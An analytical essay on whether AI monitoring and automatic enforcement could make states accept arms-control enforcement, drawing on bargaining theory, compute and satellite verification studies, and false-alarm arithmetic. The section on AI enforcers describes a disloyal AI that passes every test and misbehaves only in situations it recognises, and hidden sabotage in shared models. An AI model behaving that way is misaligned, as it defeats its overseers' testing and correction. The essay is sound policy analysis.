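# Would AI Verification and Automatic Enforcement Remove States' Reasons to Withhold Enforcement Power?

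## Enforcement power and the reasons states have refused it

Arms control treaties ask states to give up something they may later want, such as a class of weapon, a kind of test, or a stock of material. Most of these treaties provide some way to check compliance, but hardly any give an outside body enforcement power, which is the authority and the means to punish a violator without asking the member states for consent again. Governments have repeatedly refused to grant it, including governments that accepted inspectors on their own soil.

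AI has renewed interest in the subject. It could help with verification, which means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement but not acting on the finding. AI systems could read more satellite images, sensor data and trade records than any inspectorate could with human staff. Software could also carry out automatic enforcement, in which a defined trigger sets off a penalty written into the treaty, without a new political decision. Whether the two together would change governments' minds depends on why they refused enforcement power in the first place. AI might well give governments better information, but it would do less to persuade a government that fully understands the system and does not want to be bound by it.

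### The four stages

Penalising a violation takes four steps: detecting the activity, judging that it breaks the treaty, deciding to respond, and imposing the penalty. Current treaties divide these steps among different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigates allegations about chemical ones, but neither can send troops or impose trade embargoes. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, the defence analyst Roberts (2001) describes the Council's members as the court of last resort on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Council has no standing army or customs service either, so individual governments carry out its decisions.

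The judging stage can be difficult even when the facts are known. Under a ban on nuclear tests, showing that a test took place is enough to establish a violation. The treaty on biological weapons, however, permits defensive work and prohibits offensive work, and Roberts calls the line between them murky. Even a perfect camera in the laboratory would record what the scientists did but not why they did it.

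The chemical weapons treaty contains a rule that comes close to an automatic penalty. Members must stop selling certain chemicals, used by ordinary industry as well as weapons makers, to states that have not joined. A member that cheats is not subject to this rule and instead faces a political process.

### Three obstacles

States distrust inspectors and others who report violations because their reports may be wrong or biased. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, in what became known as the "Yellow Rain" allegations. It failed to build support for the charge, and Roberts writes that many American allies concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that allies may also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to punitive measures.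 Better evidence would persuade only the allies whose doubts were sincere.

Fear of espionage is the next obstacle. Information that proves compliance may also help a rival to attack or compete, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example from before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when most Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Under arms inspection, states face this dilemma permanently rather than occasionally. Finkelstein's Cold War study of inspection listed "Inspection as a Threat to Security and Stability" among the problems to solve, and some inspectors have since also worked as spies.

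Under the great-power exemption, the strongest states are not subject to enforcement, whether because of a veto, special status or sheer strength. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the body of last resort for enforcement, can veto its decisions and so block action against itself. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan for atomic energy in the 1940s partly because the plan would have removed the veto over punishment.

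### When cheating pays

A simple inequality connects the stages to a government's choice. Let G be what a state gains by cheating. Let p be the chance that somebody detects the violation, q the chance that the response follows once they have, and L the loss that the response imposes. The state complies if

G < p × q × L.

p represents detection. q represents both judging and deciding, because a violation goes unpunished whether a committee explains it away or condemns it and then ignores it. L represents the power to impose the penalty. Suppose that a state gains 10 units by cheating and loses 100 under the full penalty.

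| Situation | p | q | L | Expected loss | Does cheating pay (G = 10)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchy monitoring, hesitant response | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Near-perfect monitoring, same response | 0.95 | 0.2 | 100 | 19 | No |
| Near-perfect monitoring of a great power | 0.95 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Near-perfect monitoring, near-certain response | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100 | about 90 | No |
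| The same, against a state nobody can hurt much | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | about 4.5 | Yes |

The move from the first row to the second is the best case for AI monitoring. States are no more willing to punish violators, but the same penalty now deters cheating because a violator can no longer expect to hide. With these numbers, deterrence requires p × q to exceed 0.1, and good sensors alone can raise it above that threshold for an ordinary state.

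Raising p alone cannot deter the great power, because its expected loss is only 2 even when p is 1. The chance of a response would have to rise more than fivefold, from 0.02 to above 0.1. A response fixed in advance would achieve this, provided that it were actually carried out. Automation cannot deter cheating in the last row, where the most that anyone can inflict is 5. The expected loss can never exceed that amount, so cheating remains worthwhile whatever p and q are.

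The inequality omits several things. Governments act on their own estimates of p and q, which may be far from the true values, so a working monitoring system won't deter governments that don't believe it works. The quantities are also linked. A violation big enough to shift the military balance raises G and lowers L, since the violator can use its new strength to fend off the penalty. And many states don't want to cheat. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined by 2001. He reports a good deal of compliance by many states, but notes that some governments signed intending to cheat. The inequality matters for those governments and for any whose temptation to cheat changes after they sign.

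### After detection

Before any of the major nuclear treaties existed, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the argument in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and brought it to a wider public the following January in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" The debate over a nuclear test ban was then almost entirely about seismographs and inspection quotas.

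Roberts quotes the article as saying that a violator will look for ways to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. In the inequality, a state can lower q without hiding anything, by discouraging or circumventing a response, and a state that can absorb a response has a low L even if its violation is in the open.

Iklé doubted every response to violations available at the time. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He thought the injured country might let a past violation go to protect long-term policies that seemed more important. He considered world opinion nearly useless because people forget. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

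Iklé's most useful distinction concerns military responses. A restorative measure returns the military situation to what it would have been without the treaty. For example, if one side tests in secret, the other resumes testing. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A purely restorative response takes away only the gain, so L equals G, and the inequality becomes G < p × q × G, which can never hold. Even if detection and response were both certain, the cheater would break even. With G at 10 and both probabilities at 0.95, the expected loss is about 9, so cheating still yields a net gain of about 1. However well automation works, it cannot make the expected loss from a purely restorative response exceed the gain from cheating.

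A punitive measure goes beyond restoration. Iklé had in mind a lasting military build-up by the injured side, which would take the violation as proof of hostile intent and leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. He argued that countries that want to deter violations must show beforehand that they are ready to carry a heavier defence burden and risk a sharper arms race. A large part of the reason q is low is that punishment puts these burdens on the punisher after the violation has already happened, so each government would prefer that another one did it.

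Treaties with many members make this worse. Roberts observed in 2001 that the Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian states cared just as little about Iraq's. Few states will act against cheating that does not threaten them or their neighbours. However, Roberts also reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with an instrumental role in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, though in that case a great power was willing to organise the pressure. Iklé's question therefore counts against any proposal that stops at AI monitoring. It also gives automatic enforcement its appeal, because a response that needs no fresh decision does not depend on anyone's resolve when a violation occurs.

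### Why a promise is not enough

If enforcement is so hard, states will presumably make only deals they have no reason to break. Theorists of war have explained why this leaves so many good deals unmade.

The older explanation is the security dilemma. When no authority stands above states, the steps one state takes to make itself safer, such as buying missiles, make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. Each would be better off if all could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence. Fearon accepts this account of arms races but denies that it explains war. War is costly, so for any war there is some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. The lack of a higher authority does not by itself explain why they fail to reach that settlement.

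Two of the answers he considers have held up best. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, as Japan and Russia did. The second is that states face commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one or both could later profit by breaking it and cannot prove that they will not. He illustrates this second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce peace, neither can count on it. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in many other settings but do not help here, because the one who is cheated may be killed and unable to retaliate.

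In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that the different versions of this story share a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose states A and B share a stream of benefits worth 1 a year, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. A would win a war with probability 0.4 today but 0.7 next year, because it is growing faster. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If B waits, A will be able to expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from fighting and will settle for no less. That would leave B with at most 0.44 a year, so B attacks now if it is patient.

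Yet a permanent even split would give each of them 0.5, which is more than the 0.48 that B gets from war and far more than the 0.32 that A gets. Both know this, and neither is mistaken about the other's strength. The split fails because A would break it once A became strong.

In Powell's model, if states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, war occurs when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). For d = 0.2 the threshold is 0.25, so the example's rise of 0.3 leads to war. The same threshold applies to surprise attack, where the shift is the difference between A's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first. It also applies to disputes over territory that makes its holder stronger, such as the Golan Heights, where a single concession can shift bargaining power in the next round. In general, bargaining breaks down when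 power shifts too quickly for the savings from peace to compensate.

An enforcer could preserve the even split by making A expect a penalty of more than 0.06 a year for reneging, the difference between 0.56 and 0.5. That penalty is modest, but the enforcer must be strong enough to impose it next year, when A is strongest, and B must believe today that it will.

Two further results in Powell's paper bear on how much an enforcer could achieve. First, states may fight because permanently maintaining enough force to deter an attack costs more than trying to eliminate the threat once. A guarantor that let both sides disarm would therefore remove a cause of war as well as an expense. Second, a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement that is better for its country if victory improves the faction's chance of staying in office. Even an enormous penalty can therefore have little effect if it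 falls on the population and spares the people who made the decision.

### AI as the missing enforcer

In *AGI and Lock-in*, a long study of how durable future institutions might be, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) briefly suggest that AI could enforce agreements between countries. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Countries with serious disagreements could then agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goals embody it, and give those systems the military capability to enforce it. Because AI could take on arbitrary goals, this would offer a solution to commitment problems. They present the idea as speculative, and they consider getting other actors to agree a larger obstacle to stable institutions than the cost.

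Most of the study concerns whether such a system would stay faithful, and its reasons for preferring the system to a human institution come from that part. Officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. Software does not age, and error-correcting storage could preserve its instructions with practically no loss, with copies in many places. A ban on certain weapons of mass destruction is one of the study's examples of a goal that could be stored this way. The operators could test copies of the system in thousands of simulated crises, reset it to a known state when it has learned too much new information, and have other copies supervise it or vote on its decisions. The system would not need perfect judgement. To enforce a weapons ban, it may be enough to stop all egregious violations and interfere with very few normal activities.

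Finnveden and colleagues attach heavy conditions to all this:

- They argue that such institutions are feasible, and make no claim that anyone will probably build them.
- Somebody must first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2022 they wrote that no solution existed. They expected one to be possible with enough time and effort, and warned that failure would more likely end with misaligned AI ruling the world than with a return to ordinary politics.
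- The testers must be able to verify the system's loyalty. A disloyal system could behave well in every test and badly only in a situation that it can recognise and the testers cannot fake. Tools for reading its internal workings might close that gap, but how readable future systems will be remains uncertain.
- For stability over very long periods, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set the institution up and give it the strength to defend itself.

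The last of these conditions comes close to assuming the point in question. If most of the world's military powers would agree to arm an enforcer above them, the main historical obstacle would already be gone. The study can show that such an agreement might last once made, but not that states would make it.

The loyalty tests would also need some adapting, because the study describes one institution checking its own systems. A treaty enforcer would have several owners who distrust each other, and each would want to know whether another had planted something in the shared system while it was being built.

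A more ambitious version of the argument is that rivals lack a party that can punish defection and can also receive secret information, check it and keep it secret. Such a party would address both commitment problems and private information. Inside a country, the state fills much of this role, which is why strangers sign contracts. Some groups of states have also created an enforcer over themselves. The American states gave control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty in exchange for rules that also bind their partners. Great-power rivals have never had a candidate they would trust with the weapons, and an AI that demonstrably keeps to an agreed set of rules indefinitely might be the first.

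The United States and the EU are weaker precedents than they seem for states granting enforcement power to a central authority. Americans fought a civil war to settle whether a state could leave the union. EU members kept their armies and their right to withdraw, so the EU has a court that can fine them but no military force to back its rulings.

This version works only if AI systems can construct such a deal and people trust them enough to accept it. A government could prevent a deal by forbidding its systems to bargain. In rare cases, two states might hate each other so much that each values the other's losses for their own sake, and then the waste of war no longer gives them a reason to settle. The most serious worry is that the information problem can't be fully solved, because every tool for checking an AI system must itself be checked. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that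 training produces and that determine how it acts, does not reveal how it will behave, so a successor that two rivals train together could contain hidden sabotage.

Defenders of the idea reply that agreements have never required perfect verification. Rivals could train a system together, inspect each other's models and hold the weights in joint custody, so that neither could alter them alone. No human institution can offer comparable evidence of its own intentions. If war would be ruinous, states could accept a settlement despite some remaining doubt, because the alternative would be so much worse.

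The argument about trust is that leaders will already depend on AI by then. As armies and economies automate, the systems recommending a deal will be the ones that already run critical functions, and the deal will only have to look better than a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind. This half of the case is less convincing. A president's own engineers built the national military AI and can presumably switch it off, but a shared enforcer is useful only if no single party can do that. Confidence in the national system therefore does not carry over to the shared one, and a leader who worries about AI advisers has little reason to be reassured when one of them recommends accepting it.

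A harder problem is that advanced AI could shift power further and faster than any earlier technology, and in Powell's model, large and rapid shifts in power make bargains collapse. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a country about to build a superweapon. The country could promise not to use the weapon in return for concessions, but its rival would have little reason to believe the promise and some reason to attack at once. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that commitment problems, more than hidden information, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

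The same technology therefore makes the problem worse and might later solve it, so the order of events matters. Higher stakes give governments a stronger motive to negotiate, but also a stronger motive to strike while they can. The argument for an AI enforcer is persuasive only if there is some reason to expect that states will be able to make credible agreements before the shift in power that makes agreement urgent, and pressure to negotiate is not such a reason. The deal to build the enforcer is also vulnerable, because until the handover is complete, either side can walk away with whatever it has learned.

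### Information, credibility or power

"States do not trust enforcement" can describe three different situations, and AI would affect each differently. Some governments lack information, and would accept enforcement power if every violation were visible to everyone, with no false alarms and no leaked secrets. For others the problem is credibility. They want the bargain but expect the other members to do nothing when shown proof of a violation, so they would accept only if the response were also certain. A government that would still refuse with both detection and response guaranteed is in a conflict over power, because it objects to the outcome the system would enforce or to its own place under it.

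The European crisis of 1939 is a reason not to treat everything as the first kind. Britain had been deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and more information made war more likely. Powell points out that war came as the British government grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, not because the uncertainty lasted.

The historical obstacles are hard to categorize. An ally that doubted the Yellow Rain evidence had an information problem only if it doubted in good faith, rather than using the doubt as an excuse. A state that bars inspectors from a missile factory may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty, in which case a check that revealed only "compliant" or "not compliant" would satisfy it. With the great-power exemption, the answers to the two hypothetical questions can even point in opposite directions. If a great power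 signs a treaty expecting that nobody would dare to punish it, it is comfortable with the treaty because q is low, and an offer to raise q to 0.95 gives it a new reason to refuse.

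## What AI monitoring can detect

Treaty monitoring starts with a government declaring what it owns and what it is doing. Sensors and people supply evidence about whether the declaration is true, and software compares the two and raises an alarm if they don't match. AI greatly reduces the work of making this comparison, but it helps less with obtaining the declarations and evidence. The available evidence limits how high p, the chance that somebody detects a violation, can be.

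Most recent work concerns treaties that would limit AI development itself. Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Verification is older and better tested for nuclear weapons, and harder for biological weapons.

### Checking what a state declares

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper informed by 18 expert interviews, begin with declarations. Owners of large computing clusters would report which chips they have and what they ran on them. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

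- The declared work took place as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs on the side.
- No large cluster exists outside the declarations.

"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

Declarations help because analysts can check them against other evidence instead of searching from scratch. A meter reading of 50 megawatts proves nothing on its own. If the site also declares what it computed, an analyst can estimate how much electricity that work should have used and ask what the rest was for. AI can do this for a thousand sites at once, and can check each declaration against invoices, shipping records and the previous year's figures. It cannot find a discrepancy if someone has falsified the records consistently.

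Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four claims. The first is the chip itself, whose built-in security features could sign a record of everything it ran. This layer gives the fullest view, but the government under inspection may control the people who designed, made and operate the chips. Existing security features have a poor record even against opponents weaker than a government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

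Two more layers use separate devices, which inspectors could fit to existing chips. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, while meters would record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Software would check the meter readings for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that drew more power than those jobs needed, and physical signatures that did not match those jobs. Both layers infer the chips' activity from outside, so they have a margin of error. If the accounting is accurate to within 5%, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can hide the work of 5,000, which is a large cluster by the paper's definition.

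The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. A big AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. A government could still commit a violation with a small, well-vetted team, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be needed as AI takes over engineering work. AI may therefore reduce the number of potential witnesses even as it makes the evidence easier to read.

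AI could also search a company's internal records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes that inspectors inside AI companies could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its data and flag possible violations for review. This could save more labour than any other step in the chain, since no inspectorate could read a large company's messages and code by hand. The agents would still see only what staff had written down and the company had handed over, and inspectors would have reason to doubt a company's own agent when it searches for evidence against that company.

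### How soon the tools could work

The broadest assessment comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025. They made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would survive bad news:

- Developers can split the training of a model among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same chips produce much more capable systems.
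- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

On these assumptions, they judged that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared goal, as well as agreements to share knowledge or chips if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For joint detection of AI emergencies, the answer after five years was "maybe". For AI-enabled weapons, verifiability would improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices are mobile and their owners have strong reasons to keep inspectors away.

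How soon monitoring hardware could be ready depends on whether it sits inside or outside the chips. Harack and colleagues thought that engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to design and then spread through the world's stock. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for full coverage. Baker and colleagues point out that small margins of error may require a sensor or tap for every chip, and the research group Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Using one device per server rack would require far fewer devices but would leave more activity unmonitored.

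According to both 2025 studies, states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly, but a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until research and testing have gone much further. Both studies' estimates also depend on effort, and the five years begin only when governments start to pay for the work. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) was still making the case for what new tools could do. The AI Frontiers article relies instead on human inspectors with broad access, which avoids the wait but brings back the people whom states have historically distrusted.

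Work from 2026 has shifted attention to Baker's fourth claim, that no large cluster exists outside the declarations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They expect that inspectors could prevent violations at known sites, if only because someone can cut a building's power as a last resort, and could track new chips, because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the necessary high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect efforts to find already hidden chips to fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal objections or sovereignty, so a government might refuse the first two kinds of control long before they failed technically.

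### What satellites can count

Satellites are the obvious way to look for undeclared sites because they need nobody's permission. Nuclear arms control relied on them for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II limits on missiles and bombers in 1979, and both kept to them until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified the treaty. With no on-site inspections, they used satellite images and human, signals and electronic intelligence, and each agreed not to obstruct the other's monitoring.

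*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes returning to this arrangement with better satellites. At the time of writing, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was nearing its expiry in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda estimated that the United States then had 1,770 deployed nuclear warheads and Russia had 1,718.

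Under the proposal, both countries would keep the treaty's central limits, resume exchanging data, and arrange their weapons so that satellites could count them. Crews would open silo doors as a satellite passed to show whether a missile was inside. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry unique markings visible from space. Crews could also uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, so that satellites could count them. Satellites could not tell a nuclear re-entry vehicle from a decoy, so this would give only a maximum number of warheads. AI would play a small part in the plan by detecting, classifying and counting bombers in optical and radar images. Most of the gain comes from more satellites and from states agreeing to show their weapons, so the plan would do little about a state that has decided to hide something.

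Very large construction is difficult to hide, even when the state building it does not cooperate with monitoring. In 2021 open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China, a country previously thought to have only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. Better satellites gave people outside government a view that only intelligence agencies used to have, but the researchers still had to work out where to look. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda's team and others had been following clues in Chinese state media for years.

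Data centres are a less distinctive target than silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features analysts look for, including a large flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. The Federation applied the method to a site in the United Arab Emirates and to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the images. The images do not show the chips inside or identify the customer. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, which maps the largest sites, concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

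Watching known sites also costs less than searching a whole country for hidden ones. Commercial providers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for images. At $15, a daily image of one square kilometre around each of 1,000 known sites costs about $5.5 million a year, a trivial sum for a treaty organisation. Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once at the same price costs about $144 million, enough to watch the known sites for 26 years. AI greatly reduces the labour of examining the images in both cases, but not the cost of taking them.

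### Hidden sites

Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings because their cooling equipment, the main identifying feature, is less unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
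| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings with so small a footprint |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

Joshua Clymer's test of automated detection fits this pattern. His classifier, which picks out data centres in satellite images, found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are little evidence of exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100 equivalents rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a treaty might need to cover far smaller clusters than satellites can find. One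 of the proposals they compare would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the 10,000 figure.

Electricity records also become less useful as the load shrinks. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility company, although cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and smelters have similar ones. At 0.1 MW, a steady load is hard to pick out among those of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

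Sales records are another way to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, ten times as many as a 100,000-chip training site. If states tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and finding it would be a one-off task at the start of the treaty. But better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year, so a stock that was harmless when the treaty began might later become dangerous.

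Splitting a hidden cluster into smaller ones makes each part harder to find but gives searchers more chances. If a state spreads 10,000 chips over ten sites, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, searchers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one site. More sites also need more electricians, guards and drivers, any of whom might talk.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents hidden on the seabed and drawing 150 to 200 MW. Its heat would probably escape notice. They calculated that a current of 0.17 metres per second would carry away 200 MW fast enough to keep the sea surface within 0.3°C of normal, which is inside the natural variation. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers, at 100 or 120 hertz, but only from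 within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which is usually inside territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at these frequencies.

Building and repairing the cluster would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Large training runs also break down often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips under 35 metres of water would have one about every half hour. The study concludes that disused mines and ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places, since staff can walk in and deliveries attract no attention.

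Nuclear inspectors' own instruments have never been enough to find undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors depend heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and then investigate the suspect location. An AI monitor would probably depend on the same kind of tips. This matters for distrust because the states with the best spies would have a large say in who comes under suspicion.

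### When the evidence fits both explanations

Defensive biological work is hard to distinguish from offensive work, which makes compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention hard for any monitor to check. The convention has no verification system. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol to create one, and it has avoided the subject for most of the time since.

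On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that ...". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account published on The Trench by a veteran of the convention's meetings, notes that the remarks took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the US government published no paper explaining them.

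Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave more detail on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states compile the reports they exchange under the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". He discussed verification itself at the end of his speech but did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that officials sidestepped questions about how to ensure that an AI verification system worked.

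Meanwhile, the convention's members were discussing a new working group on compliance and verification, some of whose measures might have been legally binding. They failed to agree on their report that month and scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026. By then, the American initiative had produced a list of uses for AI but no design for a verification system that other states could accept or refuse.

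The main technical objection, which would apply to any design, is that the equipment and methods that produce a medicine can also produce a weapon. Fluegel writes that some experts increasingly believe true verification is impossible for this reason. Others are enthusiastic about AI, but he finds nobody who expects it to solve this problem by itself.

Better sensors don't help much here because the equipment they detect can be nearly as common in innocent plants as in weapons plants. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 is making weapons, and that 90% of weapons plants and 80% of vaccine plants have a certain kind of fermenter. Even a perfect camera that detects the fermenter with complete certainty would multiply the odds of a weapons plant by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which moves them from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,900.

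Evidence is useful only if it is much more common in plants that make weapons than in those that don't. For example, a plant might buy enough growth medium for ten times the vaccine it sells. If such a finding were 100 times likelier in a weapons plant, and a second, unrelated finding were equally strong, the two together would raise the odds that the plant makes weapons from about 1 in 10,000 to about even. AI could help by combining data on purchases, staffing, publications and output in this way. But it would need the plant's records, which a company may want to keep from competitors and a government from its rivals.

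Limits on AI are easier to verify when they concern quantities, such as the number of chips a developer uses for training. Limits on research are harder to verify and more like the biological case, because a short experiment with a new algorithm on a few chips may look much the same whether its purpose is allowed or forbidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt to dangerous AI development would have to address algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that advances in one do not cancel restrictions on another.

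### How many alarms would be real

Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Take 1,000 declared sites, each checked once a day, which gives 365,000 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a violation, the system raises about 3.7 false alarms a year. Suppose that a real violation happens once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that the monitor catches 99% of them. It then raises 0.198 true alarms a year, and the share of alarms that are real is

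0.198 / (0.198 + 3.65) ≈ 5%.

Over five years, the members would face about 18 false alarms and one true one. A system can be 99% accurate and still have 95% of its alarms turn out to be false. If each alarm set off a penalty, nearly all the penalties would fall on states that had done nothing wrong.

A second check greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose an inspector visits after each alarm, wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and recognises 95% of real violations. Only 0.037 false alarms a year would be confirmed, or one every 27 years, and about 84% of confirmed alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would catch 94% of violations instead of 99%.

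The checks can easily lose their independence. Suppose a site replaces its cooling system, and the work looks like a secret expansion in both satellite images and power records. A second check that uses the power records would repeat the first check's false alarm. The table shows what happens when some fraction of false alarms has a cause that always fools both checks.

| False alarms that fool both checks | Confirmed false alarms per year | Share of confirmed alarms that are real |
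| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.04 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.84 | 9% |

Two AI models that read the same images or learned from the same examples are likely to share many errors, probably far more than a satellite image and a conversation with a site engineer would. Verifiers therefore have reason to gather evidence from several of Baker's layers rather than add more software to one of them. The risk of shared errors also suggests keeping a stage between alarm and verdict. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification and then investigate more closely.

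The error rates in this example are assumptions, and the detection rate would be very hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are rarer than one in 100,000, operators would need about 300,000 checks in a row without one. With 1,000 sites checked daily, this takes ten months. To show with the same confidence that the system catches at least 99% of violations, they would need it to catch about 300 in a row. There will not be 300 real violations of any treaty to test it on, and staged violations would measure performance only against tricks that the testers have thought of.

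### Errors that somebody plans

A government that intends to cheat will first study the monitoring system and look for a method that the system misses every time. The arithmetic above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that misses are random, with a 1% chance that a cheating state escapes detection on a given day. The government might keep an undeclared job just below the power meters' margin of error, time its deliveries for when no satellite is overhead, or tamper with the inspecting AI itself. Daily checks will eventually catch a violation that was missed by chance, but they will keep missing one that is hidden by a deception that works.

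Deception can also undermine the second check. Two sensors that fail independently in ordinary use may fail together when one organisation has prepared to deceive both. A state could deliberately trigger false alarms with lawful but strange-looking activity until investigators stopped taking alarms from its territory seriously.

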